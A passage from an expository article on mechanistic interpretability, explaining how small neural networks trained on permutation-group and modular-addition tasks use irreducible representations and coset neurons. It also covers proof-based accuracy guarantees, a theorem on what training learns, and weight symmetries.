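Each pair $(b, b')$ corresponds to one neuron, or to several that do the same job. For the standard irrep, the ReLU term is exactly the coset neuron described above, with $v_1$ to $v_5$ as the values of the five places. The formula adds what happens at the output, where a neuron for "object $j$ goes to place $i$" lowers the scores of all permutations that send $j$ to $i$ and slightly raises the rest. The sum then simplifies to

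$$S(z) = C - \sum_{j=1}^{5} \text{ReLU}\big(v_{p_j} - v_{q_j}\big),$$

where $q_j$ is the place to which $y$ sends object $j$, $p_j$ is the place that $x$ would have to move to give $z$'s answer for $j$, and $C$ is the same for every input. If $z = xy$, all the places match and nothing is subtracted. Otherwise some places differ. Since both lists contain the same five values, the differences add up to zero, so at least one is positive and lowers the score. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the correct answer scores 8 and the best wrong answer 6.

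Each earlier account was therefore partly right, since the weights lie in a single irrep and the neurons are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that a weight function with both properties must have the form they give. Neither earlier account included the fact that the neurons share one vector $v$ and that there is a neuron for every pair.

The sizes of these sets may also explain a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Their networks learned the standard irrep far more often than a second irrep with matrices of the same size. The smallest set for the standard irrep has five vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the second irrep has ten vectors and needs 100 neurons.

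### Checking the explanation by proof

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each one into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others. Then it calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If the margin exceeds this bound for a pair of inputs, the real network must answer that pair correctly. A good explanation should guarantee a high accuracy in less time than it takes to run the network on every pair.

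They applied this to 100 networks trained on $S_5$, all almost perfectly accurate. With their own explanation, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. Computing the guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. With the coset explanation, the guaranteed accuracy was 0% for all 100.

The guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against the coset account, because Wu and colleagues had to choose how to turn an informal explanation into a calculation, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too severe. A high guarantee is much more informative, because the program obtains one only if the real weights are close to those the explanation predicts.

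The researchers' method also exposed gaps in their explanation, which gave a guarantee of 0% for about half the networks. In many of these, the vector $v$ varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average guarantee was 91.7% among the 55 networks with neither fault, but the researchers had identified these faults by examining networks for which the guarantee failed. So about half the networks have the same accuracy and invariance as the others but solve the task by a method that nobody had fully explained.

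Interventions on the networks were less decisive. Stander and colleagues swapped the two sets of input weights, reversed signs and added noise, and each result matched their prediction. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply and got similar results. Like the resampling tests, such interventions can more easily refute an explanation than confirm it.

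### What training provably learns

The experiments don't explain why training produces irreps. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for every finite group, each neuron ends up using a single nontrivial irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different), with probability one over the random starting weights. The neuron's weights for each of the two inputs and for the output take the form $u^\top\rho(g)\,w$ with fixed vectors $u$ and $w$, up to taking real parts, and the three sets of weights align in a way that matches the group's multiplication.

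The theorem relies on assumptions that differ from the experiments:

- The hidden neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU.
- The network trains on every pair of elements, so the theorem doesn't address generalisation to unseen pairs.
- Training first adjusts only the directions of the weights and later only their sizes.
- The first stage follows a simplified loss, which approximates the true one while all the output scores are close to zero, and takes infinitely small steps.

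The most important gap is that the theorem assumes a simplified loss. He and colleagues show that training on the true loss stays close to training on the simplified one for any fixed length of time if the initial scores are small enough. But their bound on the difference grows exponentially with time, and the theorem describes the limit of infinite training.

The theorem accounts for the irreps in these networks, and its weights have the same general form as those in the formula of Wu and colleagues. However, it doesn't require any of the vectors to come from a finite set that the group permutes, so it doesn't imply that neurons are constant on cosets.

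He and colleagues also describe the whole network for groups in which order doesn't matter, such as addition modulo 13. With many neurons, the irreps are evenly represented, and the scores are approximately proportional to 2 for the correct answer, 1 for $x + x$ and 1 for $y + y$, apart from a constant. The extra peaks come from squaring, since $(s + t)^2$ contains $s^2$ and $t^2$ as well as $st$. For (3, 4), the scores are 2 at 7 and 1 at 6 and 8, while for (5, 2) they are 2 at 7 and 1 at 10 and 4. Both pairs give the same answer but different lists of scores. In the rotation method, the scores depend only on $x + y - z$, so they are the same for both pairs. Measuring an invariance in the scores as well as the answer can therefore rule out some mechanisms, although a table could still store either set of scores.

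### Different runs learn different irreps

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on $S_5$ that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. The sign and standard irreps were the most common, but some networks learned others, and the number of irreps also varied. None learned the irrep with 6-by-6 matrices. The researchers then trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four seeds each. They concluded that all the networks use one family of methods based on irreps, but that the choice of irreps is somewhat arbitrary. Stander and colleagues describe the method in terms of cosets instead, but they also found that different networks use different mixtures of subgroups.

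Two rotation networks for addition modulo 12 can have the same invariance but different mechanisms. Suppose one uses only $k = 1$ and the other only $k = 5$, and both always answer correctly. Deleting the $k = 1$ directions breaks the first network but doesn't affect the second. The two also make different mistakes when noise is added. For 3 + 4, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 6 and 8 in the first network, but 0 and 2 in the second, which arranges the numbers in the order of the circle of fifths. An explanation of one network would therefore wrongly predict the other's errors.

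He and colleagues partially explain this randomness. In groups where the order of multiplication doesn't matter, the irrep that is strongest in a neuron's starting weights is almost surely the one the neuron learns. But their very wide networks end up with all the irreps, whereas the networks in the experiments usually keep only a few. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this gap as an open problem. The problem is to find the probability of each set of irreps as a function of the network's width and of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

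### Symmetries inside the network

Under stronger assumptions, an invariance can determine much of the structure of the weights. Levine describes a theorem by Marchetti and colleagues about networks that take functions on a group as input. If shifting the input by any group element leaves the output unchanged, each neuron's weights must form an irrep, up to a fixed linear map. The theorem assumes that the function a network computes determines its weights, except for a change of basis at each neuron. This is a strong assumption because it excludes rival mechanisms, such as the table and the dial, from the start.

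Without that assumption, different weights can still be versions of the same mechanism. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output, because $\text{ReLU}(2s) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(s)$. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections doesn't change it either. But rotating the hidden layer's values before ReLU and rotating them back afterwards usually does. If two neurons receive (3, −1), ReLU returns (3, 0). Rotating (3, −1) by 45 degrees gives (2.83, 1.41), which ReLU doesn't change, so rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0).

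In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes of this kind each activation function permits. For ReLU, they are reorderings of the neurons and positive rescalings. A statement about a single ReLU neuron is therefore meaningful as long as it doesn't depend on the neuron's index or scale, as is the case for "this neuron is constant on the cosets of a subgroup".

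These networks first represent their two inputs as vectors called embeddings, which allow much more freedom. A weight matrix multiplies each embedding before any ReLU acts on it, so we can multiply the embeddings by any invertible matrix $M$ and the next weights by $M^{-1}$ without changing anything later in the network. A claim about the third coordinate of an embedding therefore has no fixed meaning, but a claim about the subspace that all the embeddings span does, if we allow for $M$. Similarly, changing the basis of an irrep alters the individual entries of its matrices but not their traces.

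This difference helps explain why two groups of researchers described the same kind of network so differently. Chughtai and colleagues mostly measured how much of the weights and activations lay in each irrep's subspace. Mixing the neurons of the standard irrep together would leave those measurements almost unchanged but destroy the coset pattern. For example, if one neuron responds to where object 1 goes and another to where object 2 goes, their sum still lies within the standard irrep but is no longer constant on the cosets of either neuron's subgroup. Stander and colleagues noticed the cosets only when they looked at the values of individual neurons before ReLU.

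Reordering or rescaling neurons can't account for the variation between seeds. Neither change can turn a network that uses $k = 1$ into one that uses $k = 5$, because each neuron keeps its irrep. Researchers comparing two networks should therefore first match their neurons as closely as reordering and rescaling allow, and count only the remaining differences as differences in mechanism.
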